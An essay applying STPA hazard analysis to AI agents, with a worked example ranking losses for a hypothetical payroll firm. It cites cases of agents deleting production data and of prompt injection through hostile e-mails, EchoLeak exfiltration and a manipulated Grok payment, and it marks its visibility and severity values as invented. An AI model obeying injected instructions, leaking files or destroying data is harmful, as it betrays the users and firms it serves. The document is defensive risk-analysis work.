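Leveson also makes the precautionary argument. "Historical data tells us only about the past," she writes, and companies usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer acceptable. The old data can't cover the ways in which the new system differs. Even if the design stays the same, people start to use it differently. The *STPA Handbook* cites an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

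This argument applies more strongly to AI agents because companies often replace the models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt old exploits and found that newer models seldom caused harm. An analyst who relied on the original exploits would overrate those attacks and could miss attacks that work on the newer models.

However, a loss depends on more than the model. The Drift thief didn't need the model, and the stolen tokens would have worked just as well if Salesloft had upgraded it the week before. Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot, and Varonis published another about a year later. An agent's access and the routes to it often stay the same when the model changes, so old cases remain informative about both.

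An analyst who completely distrusted the record would also have no reason to examine one thing before another. Leveson doesn't distrust it completely. To assess new air traffic control tools for NASA, her team asked whether each change would reduce safety margins, introduce new kinds of failure or make existing protections ineffective. Answering those questions requires good knowledge of the old system.

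### The rule

The catalyst case suggests how to combine the three views. The years without an explosion were a poor reason to leave the catalyst out, but two explosions were an excellent reason to examine it first. A confirmed loss proves that something can happen, while the lack of one proves very little if nobody would have noticed. This leads to a rule with three parts:

- Evidence never removes a hazard from the list.
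- Evidence sets the order and depth of the analysis.
- Analysts score severity separately, and the gravest losses get full analysis at any evidence grade.

The company removes a hazard from the list only when it has made the hazard impossible, for example by disconnecting the agent from the payment system. Neither a vendor's patch nor a year without incidents is enough to remove it.

"Depth" needs a definition, or every team will claim to have analysed everything:

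| Severity of the loss | Highest grade 1 to 3 | Highest grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grave: the company may not survive it, or it does lasting harm to other people | Full | Full |
| Lesser | Short | Standard |

In a full analysis, the team takes every command that could lead to the hazard, considers the four ways it can be unsafe, covers every route (including "none"), and tests the controls on the real system. In a standard analysis, the team does this only for routes with grade 4 or 5 and writes one scenario for each of the others. A short analysis has a constraint, a review trigger, and one scenario for each route.

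The grave class works only if it stays small. Leveson warns that assuming the worst when consequences are uncertain gives every event a high severity. One solution is to assume the worst except where the company has tested a control that limits the damage. For example, the company can lower the severity of a deletion if somebody has restored the data from a backup, but not if the backup only appears in a diagram.

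### The procedure

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting the analysis early, when it can still influence the design, but notes that it also helps with systems already in use. The following steps work in both situations.

1. List the losses and score their severity before reading any cases, so that a dramatic story doesn't influence the scores. Then write the hazards that lead to each loss. Zhang and Jiang's eight categories are useful for checking the list. Under unauthorized autonomy, for example, they cite an Air Canada chatbot that committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorized. A list made only from security incidents would probably omit that kind of liability.

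2. Match cases by route and by the access that the agent held. The product's name and the model matter much less. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat an agent's tools as a separate factor from its training. They mention an agent that had remote command access to a user's machine and changed the system until the computer no longer worked. That case is relevant to any agent with such access, whoever made the model.

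3. Take the highest evidence grade for each route to the loss. The best grade on any route sets the depth of the analysis, and the grades of the separate routes show where to begin.

4. Count the confirmed losses and divide by the estimated visibility. This doesn't work for a count of zero, because zero divided by anything is still zero. For those, ask how many losses could have stayed hidden. If N losses happened and each had a chance v of becoming public, the chance that none did is

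   (1 − v)^N.

If each loss becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others, 28 thefts with a visibility of 10% have a 5% chance of all staying hidden, while two thefts with a visibility of 80% have only a 4% chance. Finding no public cases is therefore fairly reassuring for bad software releases but not for copied mail.

5. Record the reason for each position in a sentence that names the cases, such as "Second, because a bad release would reach every customer; Cline and Amazon Q are the closest cases."

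6. Set a review trigger, which is an event or date that makes somebody check the entry again.

The adjusted count should determine the order only among losses of the same severity. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not risk scores or testing priorities, and the same is true of any count in step 4.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm sells payroll software to other businesses. Its staff use an assistant that can search their email and the documents clients send in. A coding agent works on the product, with access to the live database, and runs close to the credentials used to publish new versions. Another agent pays suppliers' invoices.

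Eight confirmed cases match the firm's four losses. The cases are real, but the visibility and severity values are invented.

| Loss | Confirmed cases | Visibility (invented) | Adjusted count | Severity (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client files disclosed | 2: Drift, Vercel | 10% | 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 | Grave |
| Malicious release | 2: Cline, Amazon Q | 80% | 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 | Grave |
| Fraudulent payment | 1: the Grok transfer | 25% | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 | Lesser |
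| Production data deleted | 3: SaaStr, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS | 50% | 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 | Lesser |

Theft of client files is grave because the files contain salaries and bank details, and the firm can't get a copied file back. A malicious release is grave because it would run on every customer's machines. Deletion is in the lesser class because the firm has restored a backup of its data that the coding agent can't reach. A fraudulent payment is also in the lesser class because the firm's accounting software blocks payments above $10,000 a day.

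That limit should not depend on an AI system's judgement. Zhang and Jiang's safety gate stopped only one of ten injected tasks in their financial harm category, partly because a fraudulent payment can look legitimate if the gate isn't given the user's request.

The three methods give three different orders:

| Position | Raw count | After the visibility adjustment | With severity |
|---|---|---|---|
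| 1 | Production data deleted | Client files disclosed | Client files disclosed |
| 2 | Client files disclosed, malicious release (tied) | Production data deleted | Malicious release |
| 3 | | Fraudulent payment | Production data deleted |
| 4 | Fraudulent payment | Malicious release | Fraudulent payment |

The malicious release changes rank the most. It falls to last after the visibility adjustment, because outsiders watch public registries and would probably have reported most other malicious releases. It then rises to second because of the damage it could do.

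#### Which routes to analyse first

All four losses have reached grade 5, so none of them gets a short analysis. The grades are more useful for deciding where to begin within each loss:

| Loss | Route with the strongest evidence | Other routes with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Client files disclosed | Stolen credentials, grade 5 (Drift, Vercel) | Malicious component, grade 4 (postmark-mcp); manipulated model, grade 3 (EchoLeak) |
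| Malicious release | Stolen credentials, grade 5 (Cline, Amazon Q) | Manipulated model, grade 4 (Cline) |
| Fraudulent payment | Manipulated model, grade 5 (the Grok transfer) | Unknown route, grade 5 (14 Bankr wallets) |
| Production data deleted | No attacker, grade 5 (SaaStr and the others) | Altered agent software, grade 4 (Amazon Q) |

For client files, the team would first check who stores the assistant's access tokens and what they unlock. It would then check the add-ons, and finally test the assistant with hostile e-mails. It can't skip the e-mail test, because a loss this serious requires full analysis of every route.

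#### Which assumptions change the order

Disclosure's first place does not depend on exact visibility figures. It leads the middle column as long as its visibility is below 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%. It also leads the final column unless its visibility is above 80%, which is hard to believe for copied files.

The 25% visibility for payments is the most questionable figure. It is a guess about companies that pay false invoices, but the Grok transfer happened on a public blockchain, where thefts are much easier to see. At 90% visibility, the adjusted count for payments would be 1.1, and payments would drop to last place in the middle column. They are already last in the final column, so the firm doesn't need to decide which figure is right.

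The backup matters far more, because deletion becomes grave if the coding agent's credentials can reach it. Deletion's adjusted count of 6 then puts it second, ahead of a malicious release, and it needs a full analysis. The same would happen to payments if the daily limit were only an instruction to the model, because an attacker could then empty the account. The firm can check both facts with a simple test, but nobody can measure the visibility of copied files from inside one company.

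The counts also depend on how cases are matched. They link client files only to the mail assistant. If the coding agent can open client files too, Nx and PixelLeak become relevant, and disclosure has the most cases even in the raw count, with four. A stricter analyst might instead drop Amazon Q, because no agent held the token that the outsider used. That would halve the count for malicious releases but leave the final order unchanged.

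#### Why not multiply

Many companies would combine severity and count into a single score. Leveson objects that the ranking can then depend on the scale, and this example bears her out. Suppose the firm uses three severity levels and puts client files and malicious releases in the highest, deletion in the middle and payments in the lowest. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, deletion beats a malicious release:

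6 × 2 = 12, against 2.5 × 3 = 7.5.

With scores of 100, 10 and 1, the order reverses:

6 × 10 = 60, against 2.5 × 100 = 250.

Neither scale is more correct, so the product mostly reflects the choice of scale. Separate classes still require a judgement about which losses are grave, but a reviewer can see that judgement and challenge it.

### How the ranking goes wrong

#### Demonstrations scored as losses

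Suppose the payroll firm's analyst mistakenly adds EchoLeak and five similar tests of enterprise products to the two confirmed disclosures. The raw count rises from 2 to 8 and the adjusted count from 20 to 80. Client files already ranked first, so a reviewer who checked only the final ranking would miss the error.

Counting demonstrations as losses would distort the team's choice of routes. Six of the eight "losses" would involve a manipulated model, so the team would start with hidden text, although the two real thefts used stolen tokens. The visibility adjustment makes the error worse because it multiplies each demonstration by ten, as if most stayed secret, when researchers usually publish their results. For every grade 5 entry, a reviewer should ask who lost something and who confirmed it. The Slack AI test, which Zhang and Jiang label a "real case", would fail that check.

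#### One famous case dominates

Counting organizations instead of cases would turn Drift into more than 700 losses and give disclosure an adjusted count above 7,000, far more than any other entry. Counting cases avoids this, but it gives a campaign against hundreds of companies the same weight as a theft from one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their registry.

One case can still dominate the reasoning. A reviewer can test for this by crossing out the case that appears most often in the recorded reasons and checking which entries still have a supporting case. Without Drift, the entry for client files still has Vercel to support it and still ranks first, with an adjusted count of 10. Without the Grok transfer, the entry for payments has no confirmed theft with a known route. The payments hazard stays on the list, but the firm should know that its reasoning depends on a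 single event in a cryptocurrency wallet.

#### A patched path disappears

An analyst who reads that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak may delete the line about hostile e-mails from the hazard list. The deletion won't be visible in the final ranking, so the reviewer needs the previous version of the list and should ask about every line that was removed. When a vendor patches a flaw, the analyst should keep the hazard and update the control recorded beside it. Disconnecting the mailbox would be a reason to remove the line.

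The updated record also has to reach the people who rely on it, as Bankr found when it lost its rule against obeying Grok. Leveson gives a much more serious example in the *STPA Handbook*. Tests had disproved an assumption about the space shuttle's O-ring seals many years before the Challenger disaster, but nobody entered the change in the database that officials used for the launch decision.

#### The order depends on one source

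Kumar and colleagues removed each of their ten largest sources in turn and recalculated the share of records with realized harm. The share ranged from 23% to 31%, compared with 24% when all sources were included. A company can do the same with its ranking by leaving out one publisher or one case at a time.

The payroll firm's raw order fails this test. If the analyst drops any one of the three deletions, the top three losses tie at two cases each. The final order is more stable, mainly because it depends mostly on the severity classes, which the firm chose itself. Dropping one of the deletions ties third and fourth place at an adjusted count of 4, but dropping any other case does not change the order. A reviewer with limited time should therefore question the severity classes before the counts.

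Leveson observes in the handbook that people are also less likely to challenge a risk assessment that contains numbers. Invented values need labels in the table itself, because somebody will copy the table into a presentation without the surrounding text.

### When to look again

Leveson calls an event that should prompt a check a "signpost". For each assumption, she recommends writing down how and when to check it and what to do if it is false. For the payroll firm, the record could look like this:

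| Assumption | Check | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent can't delete the spare copy of the live data | Try to delete a test file there with the agent's credentials, and restore the latest copy | Every three months and after any change of hosting | Treat deletion as grave |
| The accounting software blocks payments above $10,000 a day | Attempt a larger payment to one of the firm's own accounts | After every update to the payment agent | Suspend the agent and treat payments as grave |
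| No automated job that reads strangers' text shares files or credentials with the release job | Inspect the build settings | After every change to them | Separate the jobs and replace the release credentials |
| Nobody has confirmed a theft through a manipulated mail assistant | Search the catalogues and ask the vendor | Every month and after each patch for the assistant | Raise that route to grade 5 and analyse it alongside stolen tokens |
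| The assistant can open only mail and client documents | Compare its connections with the approved list | Whenever somebody adds a connection | Match the cases again |

The firm should agree on the last column in advance. Leveson warns that people tend to explain away a stressful warning, particularly when acting on it would conflict with another goal. For example, the manager of the payment agent will have good reasons not to suspend it at the end of the month. She suggests that somebody outside the project may have to do the checking.

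An assumption can stay false for a long time if nobody is responsible for checking it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew received conflicting instructions from the ground controller and the on-board collision-avoidance system. The system's designers had assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow the system over the controller. According to Leveson, the airline involved had not done so for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible had failed to check.

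A hazard that occurs without causing a loss is also a trigger. If the payroll firm's assistant sends a client's file to an address that no longer exists, nobody reads the file and the incident may seem too minor to report. Leveson advises a complete review of the process that was supposed to prevent such an event.
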